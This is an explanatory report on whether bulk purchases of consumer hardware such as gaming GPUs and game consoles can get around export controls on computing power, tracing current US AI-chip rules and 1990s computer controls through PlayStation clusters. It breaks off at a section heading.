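# Can Bulk-Bought Consumer Hardware Get Around Limits on Computing Power?

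## Why governments limit computing power, and what counts as consumer hardware

Limits on computing power are laws and regulations that restrict who may buy, own or use powerful computers. The best known are export controls, which require a seller to get a government licence before shipping certain goods abroad. In the 1990s the United States controlled the export of whole computers. In October 2022 it began to control exports of the advanced chips used to build artificial intelligence (AI), and a year later it added to those rules with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls, and its chip rules are aimed mainly at China.

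Game consoles, home computers and gaming graphics cards mostly fall outside these limits. A graphics card is a circuit board built around a graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, and AI developers now use them for their heaviest work. Gaming GPUs share much of their design with the controlled ones, so a buyer who cannot get controlled machines could try to buy thousands of permitted devices and link them. How well this works depends on what the rules count, what the devices can do, and how much of their power they keep when linked.

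### Why restrict hardware at all

Some military work depends heavily on computing power. Designers of nuclear weapons simulate explosions instead of setting them off, and code-breakers try enormous numbers of possible keys. AI is the newest of these uses and now dominates the official case for controls. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security argues that large amounts of computing power could train and run AI systems that help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, coordinate cyber-espionage, and spread disinformation. This is the government's justification for its own rule, and it explains the motive but not how much computing each use would take.

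The same rule leaves out "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products and posts, because the bureau does not see the same threat in them. This software can run on the same chips that the rule otherwise restricts, so the government is concerned with how chips are used and restricts the hardware as a proxy.

Governments use computing power as a stand-in because hardware is easier to control than the other things an AI developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. A chip is a physical object that only one person can use at a time, and whoever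 holds it can keep others from using it. Officials can count chips and compare their specifications, which they cannot do with talent. A handful of firms also dominate the key steps in making the most advanced chips, so officials have few places to watch.

Large AI installations are also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 Nvidia H100s, leading AI chips when they wrote, would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

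The argument applies better to large data centres full of specialised chips than to consumer hardware. Smaller groups of devices in several ordinary buildings would stand out less, and Sastry and colleagues concede that training spread over many sites, or done on lower-quality chips, could make detection harder if it became practical. They also note that consumer chips are growing powerful enough to serve purposes that the controls aim to prevent. Yet they advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. This advice is in tension with their concern about consumer chips, because a large stock of consumer devices consists entirely of small-scale computers.

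### Units and terms

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 2.5 × 1.3. The number of FLOP measures the amount of computing done, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. A person who does one sum every ten seconds works at 0.1 FLOP/s. An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s when working with 16-bit numbers, which each take up 16 binary digits.

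Training means producing an AI model from data, for instance by having a program process a vast body of text until it predicts the next word well. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. A single training run takes far more computing than a single answer, but Sastry and colleagues report that most AI computing goes to inference because so many people use the models. A training run is one job that thousands of chips must share, while each user's question is a separate job.

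A cluster is a set of separate computers connected by a network so that they can work on one task. Ten thousand game consoles, for example, become a cluster when their owner connects them and gives each a part of the same calculation. The interconnect is the set of links over which the chips or machines exchange data. Sending 100 gigabytes takes 8 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second, but more than 13 minutes over a link of 1 gigabit per second, which is common in home equipment. A chip that needs the data to continue sits idle until they arrive.

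Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real task achieves. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) on 10,000 H100s would take about 117 days at peak speed, but about 290 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power equal to the peak performance of one H100. For example, fifty devices that each have a tenth of an H100's peak speed add up to five H100-equivalents. The unit is convenient but can mislead because it leaves out memory, interconnect and utilisation, and the fifty devices may do much worse than five H100s on those measures.

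US export rules score a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a legal commentary on the November rule, lists the H100's TPP as about 15,832.

### Four places to set a limit

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power above which a legal duty applies, such as getting a licence or filing a report. It can apply to a single chip, a machine, a linked group of machines or a training run. For example, a firm in a country under US restrictions might buy 10,000 identical consumer devices, each containing a single chip with a TPP of 1,500, a little under a tenth of an H100's. Together, the devices would have a TPP of 15 million, equivalent to about 950 H100s.

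A limit that applies to each chip separately allows the firm's purchase. The main US limit of this kind starts at a TPP of 4,800, with a lower cut-off for some chips (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). Each of the firm's 10,000 chips scores 1,500, and the size of the order doesn't affect that score.

A per-machine limit applies to the combined computing power of all the chips in one machine, so it would catch a manufacturer who packed many modest chips into a powerful server. The firm's devices hold one chip each, so each device has no more computing power than its chip. The order therefore passes this limit too, unless the authorities have set it low enough to cover a single household device. A limit that low would also restrict everyone else who buys the device.

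Only a limit on a linked group counts the firm's 10,000 devices together. The US rule of November 2026 uses this approach for data centres abroad that supply computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. Its threshold is 12 million aggregate TPP (the combined TPP of many chips), which 758 H100s would exceed, according to National Law Review. On arithmetic alone, the firm's devices exceed it too. Dividing them between two cities and connecting the sites would not reduce the total. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the total covers separate sites that operate as a single pooled resource, whether they are connected physically or digitally.

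The firm could still avoid the limits in two ways. Ten thousand unconnected devices in a warehouse do not form a group, and an official who sees only the sales records cannot tell what the buyer will do with them. The duty in the US rule also falls on suppliers of controlled goods, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as generally advanced AI chips and servers. Suppliers would have no reason to apply for a licence for a hall with no controlled chips, however large its total computing power.

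The level of a group limit matters as much as its form. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second if it was in one data centre and had links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The firm's devices would reach less than a hundredth of that computing speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and ordinary home networking would be too slow to meet the link threshold.

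The same order also set a limit for individual training runs, requiring developers to notify the government about most models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation on a console counts the same as one on an H100, so using consumer devices does not help a developer stay under the limit. But buying the hardware does not trigger the requirement, and inference does not count towards it. The firm would need about 3.4 years at peak speed to reach 10²⁶ operations, and more than 11 years at 30 per cent utilisation. Even then, the authorities would depend largely on the developer to report the run, and a developer outside their jurisdiction has little reason to do so.

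### Three meanings of "evade"

"Evade" can mean anything from ordinary shopping to crime, so a claim that consumer hardware lets a buyer evade controls means little unless the reader knows which kind of conduct is involved.

A buyer can buy goods that fall below the limit, as the invented firm does when it faces a limit on single chips. This breaks no rule and requires no favour from the regulator. Manufacturers can also design a product to score just under the limit, which is a persistent problem for anyone trying to define the limit in technical terms.

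A buyer may also purchase goods that score above the limit but are exempt from the rules. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains how this worked for high-end gaming cards. Exporting these cards to China required a licence in principle, but they qualified for a licence exception, which allowed export without an individual licence, because their makers had not "designed or marketed" them for data centres. This route is also lawful, but it is less secure for the buyer because the Bureau of Industry and Security had discretion to refuse the exception for a particular product or customer without changing the numerical limit.

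The remaining option is to buy controlled goods illegally. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a computer hardware outlet, describes middlemen in Asia who connect buyers with sellers of banned GPUs. It also mentions the arrest in California of two Chinese nationals accused of smuggling GPUs worth tens of millions of dollars. Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million by November 2026.

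Bulk purchases of permitted consumer hardware raise the question of whether a government's rules cover the right goods, whereas smuggling is a matter of how well the government enforces them. The boundary between the two can move. If the bureau withdraws an exception, a gaming card that was legal to ship last month becomes contraband, and IAPS includes a scenario in which stricter enforcement pushes a Chinese stockpiler partly into illicit trade. Press reports add to the confusion when they call a card "compliant", which can mean either that it scores under the limit or that it scores over the limit but is exempt.

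Two similar cases are easy to confuse with these. A company that rents time on chips in a foreign data centre gets computing power without buying any hardware, and the November 2026 rule is aimed mainly at that practice. A company that fills a data centre with gaming cards may breach Nvidia's licence for the cards' software, which prohibits such use, but that breach is not in itself an export offence.

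### Three classes of hardware

In this report, consumer hardware means goods sold to households: consoles, personal computers, and consumer cards, which are graphics cards for home computers and games. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 is the leading example of these cards. Writers also call them "gaming GPUs" or "commodity GPUs".

A workstation card is a graphics card for professional desktop computers, sold to customers such as engineers and film studios. Its design can be very close to that of a consumer card. According to Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*, the RTX Pro 5500 has the same number of processing cores as the RTX 5090, a gaming card, but has 84 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and reportedly costs about $11,400.

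A data-centre accelerator, such as the H100 or the B300, is a chip built to run AI or scientific work in large linked groups. These chips are the main target of US controls.

The legal test that IAPS describes separates chips meant for data centres from all others, so it does not distinguish gaming cards from workstation cards. Journalists often group the two together as well. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs* relays a *Financial Times* report that Chinese technology companies bought more than a million such cards in a year to make up for a shortage of AI chips. Of the three models that reportedly make up most of the purchases, only the RTX 5090 is a consumer card, while the RTX Pro 6000D and the RTX Pro 5000 are workstation cards. The total is not broken down by class, so gaming cards could be most of it or a small part, and the figure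 does not prove that consumer goods are filling Chinese data centres.

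## Export controls on computers in the 1990s and the rise of clusters

The United States faced an earlier version of this problem in the 1990s, when it controlled exports of whole computers and people abroad were learning to link cheap ones. At first there were few supercomputers to monitor. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, reports that from 1984 to 1991 the United States and Japan, the two main makers, controlled exports of the ten or so fastest models.

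### A speed score for each machine

In 1991, a numerical limit measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) replaced the list. A computer's score was the number of operations it could do per second if its processors never had to wait. One MTOPS is roughly a million FLOP/s, but the formula also covered operations other than decimal arithmetic and adjusted for the length of the numbers, so officials could compare desktop machines and supercomputers on the same scale. The formula did not account for how fast a computer fetched data from memory or passed it between processors.

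In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence for any export above 195 MTOPS. Four years later it began to vary the limit by country, and McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress, describe the four groups, or tiers, that it used:

- Tier 1 was made up of close allies such as Japan, Canada and the countries of Western Europe, which could buy any computer without a licence.
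- Tier 2 included South America, South Korea and parts of central Europe, with a limit of 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3 was for countries where the government feared weapons proliferation, among them China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Military buyers there needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS and everyone else above 7,000.
- Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could expect a refusal.

Exporters made many sales below these limits under a licence exception, and they themselves certified that each sale met the conditions. The same kind of provision later covered high-end gaming cards.

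The limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 then rose five times in six years. The table uses dates and values from McLoughlin and Fergusson.

| Year | Licence required above (MTOPS) | Whom the limit covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports in general |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports in general |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| 1999 (announced) | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| 2000 (announced) | 20,000, then 28,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
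| 2001 | 85,000 | Buyers in Tier 3 |
| 2002 | 190,000 | Buyers in Tier 3 |

### Why the limit did not hold

The increases followed the computer market more than any new judgement about China or Russia. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, complained that officials raised the limits because fast computers had become widely available, without working out which military uses the higher limits would allow. The 2002 increase reportedly fitted a single product. A popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips scored 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new limit.

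An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete. *Trade Controls on Computers No Easy Goal*, a *Los Angeles Times* article by Gosselin (1999), reported that by June 1999 the most powerful personal computers scored about twice the US limit. This must have been the limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, since most new desktop computers scored only 6,000 to 12,000 even in 2004. Many home computers of 2004 were still above the limit that civilian buyers in China had faced in 1996. In 1999, officials were also studying whether the chip in Sony's forthcoming PlayStation 2 needed a licence.

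A buyer could also make a machine more powerful after it arrived. In 1994 Silicon Graphics, an American maker of workstations (powerful desktop computers for engineers), sold a two-processor version of one server for $128,000 and an 18-processor version for $1.2 million. The small version fell below the limit, but its owner could turn it into the large one by switching it off, adding processor boards and restarting it, and the manufacturer might never find out. In 1999 a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox, which investigated technology transfers to China, published a similar warning from the Defense Department. According to the committee's section *Concerns Over High Performance Computer*, a buyer could declare a system under 7,000 MTOPS and later add processors that each scored under 2,000, and nobody had to report the second purchase.

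In January 2003 the government went further and stopped requiring licences to export general-purpose processors to civilian buyers in nearly every country. A Chinese company could then import any number of these processors without a licence, although a finished computer above 190,000 MTOPS still needed one.

Clustering was even easier, because the owner did not have to open the machines and each one stayed under the limit. The Cox committee reported that Chinese buyers were already clustering lower-end machines. Its public report is less definite about how they used them, and according to Gosselin, the committee warned only that China might be using such machines for weapons work.

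### Which computers officials could keep track of

Goodman and colleagues treated the limit as a practical question of which computers governments and manufacturers could track at a tolerable cost. They looked at size, price, age, the number sold, the sales channel and how easily an owner could upgrade the machine without help. The number sold mattered a great deal, because a manufacturer can know where a dozen machines are but has little hope of tracking tens of thousands. The companies they asked said tracking would break down somewhere between about 200 units and several thousand, a range that any successful consumer device passes almost at once.

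They judged that export controls stopped working on a computer model about two years after its launch, once enough units had sold and a second-hand market had formed. On this basis, they estimated that governments could not control computers below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, and they expected this threshold to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

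In June 1995, at least 250 installations worldwide were above the line. These were mostly large machines that the makers sold directly and serviced with their own staff, who could notice misuse. Most military applications that the study examined fell below the line, including the design of a working nuclear weapon. The limit could therefore still protect some advanced work, such as military weather forecasting and the design of submarine sensors, but it could no longer stop a country from doing the basic nuclear calculations.

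The study found that most clusters of workstations could not be controlled, because a buyer could get the computers and network equipment on the open market and download the software for free. It still advised the government not to base the limit on the performance of clusters. It based its own figures on single machines whose processors shared one memory, because a cluster with the same total score was useful for fewer tasks.

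A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), gave clusters more weight. It concluded that hardware controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". The Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) listed the networking of smaller systems among the study's key findings.

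### The case for keeping controls

Defenders of the controls made the good technical argument that some problems can't be split into parts for computers to solve separately. Ray tracing, a method of drawing realistic images, can be split this way because one machine can work on one part of a picture without results from the others. But weather forecasting is what engineers call tightly coupled. The weather in each region depends on the regions around it, so the machines must exchange results at every step of the calculation.

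In 1995, the networks that linked workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside an integrated parallel computer in both bandwidth and latency. Goodman and colleagues report that clusters of up to about 16 workstations could match integrated machines on many applications. The clusters did poorly on weather prediction, shallow-water models and some large systems of equations.

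A better network could change the result. The study cites a computer model that predicted how 256 IBM workstations would perform in tracing chemicals through the air over Los Angeles. The cluster outperformed both a 16-processor Cray supercomputer and a 256-processor Intel machine, but only with a fast network, a file system that many machines could use at once and very efficient messaging software. This prediction was for one task that divides easily among processors, so it is little evidence of how clusters would handle weather or weapons codes.

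The Cox committee, a select committee of the United States House of Representatives, pointed out that in many national security problems the data at one point affect values at other points. Such problems suited vector computers, which pass data through a series of steps like an assembly line. Vector computers were also easier to program than parallel processors, and they used custom-made memory connections that were under export control.

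The skill to program large parallel machines was scarcer than the hardware. Builders of these machines spent most of their investment on software, and users often had to rewrite their programs to get good performance. Computing power also did not replace knowledge, such as the data from real tests needed to simulate a nuclear explosion. Few countries have this data, and all of them guard it.

So a government could accept that clusters worked and still want controls, to slow rivals and raise their costs. William Reinsch, who ran the US programme, made a similar argument to Gosselin. *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive* (Arquilla, 1996) describes a nineteenth-century parallel in which British restrictions on steam engine exports raised the cost of France's naval programme by more than 35 per cent, and France responded by building up its own steam engine industry. Arquilla favoured a limit that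 rose each year with the technology, which would keep some of the delay while giving rivals less reason to build their own computers.

The defenders' other safeguard was the end-use check, in which American officials visit a buyer to see how a computer is being used. A 1997 law required these checks for computers above 2,000 MTOPS sent to Tier 3 countries. When the Cox committee reported, the government had made only one in China. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official told Congress that about 700 checks were outstanding, some of them for computers that no longer needed a licence, and that China had refused access to some advanced machines. Even a perfect system of checks would have missed most clusters, because the individual computers in them were below the threshold for inspection.

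The technical argument was right for many problems in 1995, but it depended on networks being poor. The MTOPS score did not measure network quality, and the limit did nothing to stop networks from improving. One proposal was to restrict exports of switches, interface cards and other equipment for linking computers. Critics answered that such goods were cheap and that other countries sold them too. According to the GAO, the industry thought only some of the most advanced network technology could be controlled.

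### Beowulf, System X and PARAM

NASA's first Beowulf cluster, built in the mid-1990s, joined 16 Intel 486 processors, a type common in home computers, over a network of 10 megabits per second. It reached 50 million FLOP/s on real applications, a twentieth of its builders' goal of a billion. In 1996 two other groups reached that goal, one at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the California Institute of Technology, the other at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They used 16 of Intel's newer Pentium Pro processors each and a network ten times as fast, and the cost was about $50,000. Both machines ran cosmology simulations.

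Performance rose twentyfold in this case with no additional processors. The gain came from improvements in mass-market chips and networks, which were available to anyone who could buy the parts. The clusters of 1996 were still too slow to undermine the limits. A billion FLOP/s is roughly 1,000 MTOPS. The rules counted theoretical peak speed, which is always higher than measured speed, but the civilian limit for China was then 7,000 MTOPS.

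Larger clusters followed. Gosselin found that universities in Berlin, Seoul and Bangkok claimed on their websites to have built parallel computers with speeds above the US limits, and the Bangkok group offered a guide to making one from cheap PCs. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer called System X from Apple desktop computers. As an American university, it needed no export licence to buy American computers and so was not evading the controls, but System X took the method from small laboratory clusters to a major installation.

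India is the clearest case of a country that built its own machines because of the controls. The United States let India install a Cray X-MP supercomputer at its weather bureau in 1986, but under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it, so the common account that India was refused a supercomputer is only partly right. Goodman and colleagues write that Indian engineers turned to building their own machines out of frustration with these safeguards and with the price of foreign supercomputers.

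In 1992 India introduced the PARAM 8600. It combined Intel's i860 processor, which did the calculations, with the transputer, a British chip whose built-in communication links made it easy to connect to others. With 64 processors it had a peak speed of 1.5 billion FLOP/s, roughly the threshold the United States would set for supercomputers in 1994. India installed more than 30 PARAM systems at home and abroad, including in Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom. By 1996, Arquilla reports, India's best machines were about twice as fast as those in Russia and China, even though the United States had followed a very restrictive policy towards India.

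PARAM is good evidence that a buyer can get around a limit on machines by purchasing parts, but it used commercial processors on purpose-built boards, which is quite different from linking household devices. It also took considerable effort. The Indian centre that developed PARAM employed more than a hundred software developers, and moving programs onto the new machines remained one of its main concerns.

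### The change to adjusted peak performance

By 2001 the GAO, a Defense Department advisory board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, had all called for ending the MTOPS limit. President Clinton had supported abolishing the controls on computers, but the 1997 law prevented this. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's requirements.

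In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, approved a new measure of computer performance, called adjusted peak performance, and the United States switched to it in 2006. It is the adjusted peak rate at which a computer adds and multiplies decimal numbers of at least 64 bits, which matter in scientific simulation. The unit is the weighted teraflop (a teraflop is a trillion operations per second). Processors that are fast only with shorter numbers, as many graphics chips are, score low on this measure, whereas the current US score for AI chips also counts operations on shorter numbers.

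Supporters of a limit in teraflops hoped it would confine the controls to machines rare enough to track. This was a sensible response to the spread of fast desktop computers, but it did little about clustering. The score is still a theoretical peak, so it does not measure the network or predict how well linked machines will work together. CSIS had warned in 2001 that no single number could do either for systems made of many computers. A buyer could also import a hundred ordinary computers and link them at home without importing a machine above the limit.

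## Game consoles as supercomputers

Game consoles are tempting parts for a home-made supercomputer because they have processors built for fast graphics, shops sell them by the million, and their makers may charge little more than they cost to build, or even less. Sony's PlayStation 2 alarmed export officials almost as soon as it launched in Japan in March 2000. Over the next decade, American laboratories built clusters from it and its successor, the PlayStation 3. These clusters are well documented, but the best-known story, that Iraq bought thousands of consoles for its military, comes from anonymous sources.

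### Japan's export permit

In April 2000, Japanese newspapers reported that the Trade Ministry would require a permit to export the PlayStation 2. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*, this was because parts of the console could process high-quality images quickly, as missile guidance systems do. In such a system, a camera on the missile sends pictures to a distant operator, who corrects its course. The ministry was worried about console parts being used in a weapon, not about thousands of consoles being joined into a supercomputer, but news reports about Iraq later cited the permit as a sign that governments took the supercomputer idea seriously.

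A wire report in Widescreen Review, a home-cinema magazine, gave the console's legal category as "general-purpose products related to conventional weapons". No game console had come under Japan's foreign trade law before. Accounts of the timing differ slightly. Hong (2000), writing for the trade site Game Developer, says the console was first controlled in early March because of its encryption technology, and again in April because of its possible use in weapons. In another Widescreen Review wire report, a ministry official dated the controls to March.

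The rule required a licence to export more than $472 worth of the controlled goods. A console cost $376, so a traveller could take one abroad without a licence, but not two. Offenders risked up to five years in prison or a fine of $18,900. Because the rule limited total value, the size of an order mattered, whereas the American limits of the time applied to each machine separately.

But the rule applied only to goods leaving Japan, so it didn't stop anyone from buying a thousand consoles in Tokyo and linking them there. It also allowed exports with a permit. Sony expected to get one and dismissed the restrictions as little more than paperwork. It planned to ship three million consoles each to Europe and the United States by the end of 2001, and a buyer in an American toy shop would need no permission from the Japanese government. By 18 April the ministry was already simplifying the procedure,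 and the trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, told reporters that the console was "after all, a general-purpose product", as Widescreen Review relayed.

### The claim about Iraq

The American website WorldNetDaily published the earliest known version of the Iraq story, *Why Iraq's buying up Sony PlayStation 2's* (Farah, 2000), on 19 December 2000. Farah attributed the story to a secret report by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. He wrote that the agency believed buyers had shipped as many as 4,000 consoles from the United States to Iraq in two or three months, and that the FBI and the Customs Service were investigating. Unnamed intelligence sources told him that 12 to 15 linked consoles could control a pilotless aircraft. They thought linked consoles could also calculate missile trajectories or help design nuclear weapons.

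Farah explained the purchases by saying that United Nations sanctions banned nearly all computer hardware but not game consoles. He added that Jordanian and Turkish inspectors rarely examined shipments under 100 pounds. A console weighed just over 4 pounds, so 4,000 would have required more than 160 such shipments, even without packaging.

The loophole was narrower than he suggested. *Saddam Couldn't Get Playstations If He Tried* (Krebs, 2000) reports that American export law set its own limit for Iraq of only 6 MTOPS per processor, compared with 28,000 for most of the world. Robert Majak, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Krebs that the PlayStation 2 almost certainly exceeded 6. Sending consoles from American shops to Baghdad would have been smuggling under American law, regardless of what United Nations rules allowed.

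Majak also doubted that a government would bother. Desktop computers that scored up to 6,500 MTOPS were easier to find than Sony's console. Sony's spokeswoman, Molly Smith, called the story "completely unsubstantiated" and said that anyone who claimed to have a large number of consoles was probably joking. Sony had an obvious interest in denying the story, but the consoles were so scarce that some American parents were bidding up to $1,000 for one.

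Huffman (2000) reported two more objections for the news agency UPI in *Experts weigh in on Iraqi Playstations*. Eric Newhouse, who worked for a game review website, said the console as sold could not link processors in parallel. John Carey, a defence consultant, said Iraq's old Soviet missiles were too inaccurate for better computers to make them a threat. The British legal news service Out-Law quoted a source close to British intelligence who called the concern "complete cobblers" and said Iraq had plenty of PCs. This source was also anonymous, so the remark is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with Majak's.

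Newhouse's objection was correct in December 2000 but soon out of date. Farah himself mentioned that Sony's hard drive and network connection would not go on sale until the following year. Until then, a buyer with 4,000 consoles would have lacked the standard equipment for linking them.

The story spread quickly despite thin evidence. The Register's *Iraq buys 4000 PlayStation 2s in world conquest bid* (2000) traced it to WorldNetDaily on the day it appeared and compared it to an old rumour that the Soviet military was collecting Sinclair home computers for their chips. Krebs writes that NBC and other outlets then cited an unnamed customs officer, who said that consoles were disappearing from toy shops around Detroit. This may have been a second source or a repetition of the first. Within weeks, a Japan Times editorial used the case to illustrate how hard it is to control goods with both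 civilian and military uses, though it mentioned the doubts about the story.

None of these reports included the intelligence document, or evidence of a seized shipment or an Iraqi machine made of consoles. The purchase remains a rumour, and there is no known evidence that Iraq ever built a cluster.

### Seventy consoles in Illinois

The first reliably documented large PlayStation cluster belonged to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois, which announced it in May 2003. NCSA's director, Dan Reed, said in the centre's *Playing the Supercomputer Game* that to his knowledge nobody had made these consoles work as a large cluster before. His team wanted to see whether cheap game hardware could do scientific work.

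By then Sony was selling a kit that let owners run Linux, the free operating system that most scientific clusters used. The kit included a hard disk and a network adaptor and cost about as much as the console. Markoff (2003) reported in the *New York Times* that the team had bought 100 consoles, linked 70 through a network switch and kept 30 in reserve, all for a little more than $50,000. For the hardware, the team only had to put the consoles in a rack and plug them in, though one of the scientists said that unpacking them took a lot of time.

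The researchers believed the machine might perform half a trillion operations a second. Markoff gives the peak speed of the console's custom chip as 6.5 billion operations a second, and 70 times that is 455 billion. To come close to the estimate, every chip would have to run at nearly full speed all the time.

In practice the chips ran much more slowly than their theoretical 4.8 billion FLOP/s each. *CASTEP on a Playstation?*, a set of slides by physicists interested in the same idea, reports up to 900 million FLOP/s on matrix multiplication. A reader's comment on *Playstation 2 Linux Cluster at NCSA* (Mr. Spock, 2003), a post on the discussion site Slashdot, gives only 320 million, with 900 million as a target. Both figures are second-hand. If they refer to a single console, as they seem to, the chip reached between 7 and 19 per cent of its theoretical speed on a task that suits this kind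 of chip well.

Part of the trouble was that the team had not yet written software that could move data in and out of the chip fast enough. Memory was a harder limit. Each console had 32 megabytes, too little for many scientific programs however well the team wrote them. The cluster did run useful calculations in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together. Such simulations used more time on the US Energy Department's supercomputers than anything else. Several outside experts told Markoff that the console's memory and bandwidth would prevent wider use. One of them, Gordon Bell of Microsoft, thought the cluster might be best at driving large display walls for the Defense Department.

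Chemists at the same university had tried an ordinary chemistry program on a PlayStation 2. It ran about as fast as on a PC with a 600-megahertz Pentium III, a common processor of the time, although their first version did not use the console's fastest arithmetic units. This supports Majak's remark about Iraq. A buyer with ordinary programs and no specialists to rewrite them would have done about as well with PCs.

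### The PlayStation 3 in universities

The PlayStation 3 of 2006 was a much better candidate. Sony had designed its processor, the Cell, with IBM and Toshiba, and IBM wanted from the start to use the chip in data centres as well. The Cell combined one general-purpose core with eight simpler ones that did arithmetic very quickly. An owner's programs could use six of those eight. Early models also let owners install Linux without a separate kit.

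Frank Mueller, an engineer at North Carolina State University, had a cluster of eight PlayStation 3 consoles running in January 2007. NC State's *Sony PS3 Cluster (IBM Cell BE)* lists 256 megabytes of memory and a 1-gigabit-per-second network connection for each console. *NC State Engineer Creates First Academic Playstation 3 Computing Cluster* (Webster, 2007) quotes Mueller on the shortage of memory and mentions the chip's limited speed in double precision, which means arithmetic with 64-bit numbers. Games rarely need such precision, but small rounding errors can build up over the millions of steps in a scientific simulation.

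Gaurav Khanna, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth who simulates black holes, did the most scientific research with game consoles. According to *The PlayStation Supercomputer* (Moss, 2018), Khanna felt unable to ask the National Science Foundation for money to buy consoles, so he asked Sony, which gave him eight. His university later paid for eight more. By 2018, he and his colleagues had published about 20 papers using PlayStation clusters. In one, they simulated a particle hitting a black hole that was already spinning almost as fast as physics allows, and found that the impact could not push it past the limit.

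Khanna estimated that a conventional system would have cost ten times as much, and that one $400 console did the work of 16 to 32 processor cores in servers that cost several thousand dollars. He owned the cluster, and his estimates apply to his own program, which suited the Cell processor, but the published papers show that the cluster worked.

A code-breaking project in Switzerland comes closer to the uses governments fear. Arjen Lenstra's laboratory in Lausanne built a cluster of 200 consoles in 2008 and set a record by solving a 112-bit elliptic-curve problem, a small version of the problem that protects many encrypted messages. The consoles' slow links and small memories mattered little because the search splits into parts that seldom need to exchange data. Real systems used longer keys, which are vastly harder to break.

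The largest console system relied on volunteers rather than a bulk purchase. Folding@home, a Stanford University project that simulates how proteins fold, asked PlayStation 3 owners to lend their machines over the internet, and each console worked on its own piece of the problem. More than 15 million consoles took part over five and a half years, Moss reports, and they supplied 74 per cent of the project's computing power when it became the first system to reach a thousand trillion FLOP/s in single precision (32-bit arithmetic).

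Other teams struggled. Engineers from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the California Institute of Technology tried to move several of their programs to a PlayStation 3 cluster. In their talk, *Porting Some Key Caltech & JPL Applications to a PS3 Cluster*, Springer, Upchurch and colleagues (2008) said they had not finished any of the tasks. David Bader, who directed a research centre for the Cell processor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Moss that programming the chip required skilled, specially trained programmers.

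### Why Roadrunner used a different Cell

In 2008, IBM built the Roadrunner supercomputer for Los Alamos National Laboratory to model how US nuclear weapons decay. It had 12,960 Cell chips and 6,480 conventional AMD processors, and it was the first machine to sustain a thousand trillion FLOP/s on Linpack, the standard test for ranking supercomputers.

Roadrunner, sometimes cited as proof that PlayStation hardware can do nuclear weapons work, used a revised version of the PlayStation's Cell chip. The revised chip had much faster double-precision arithmetic and supported more memory, the two areas where Mueller's cluster had been weak. A machine built from the original chip would have done poorly on Linpack, which uses 64-bit numbers. IBM also put the revised chips in purpose-built servers with a fast network, and the whole system cost about $100 million. A buyer could not have built an equivalent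 from retail consoles.

### The Air Force's Condor

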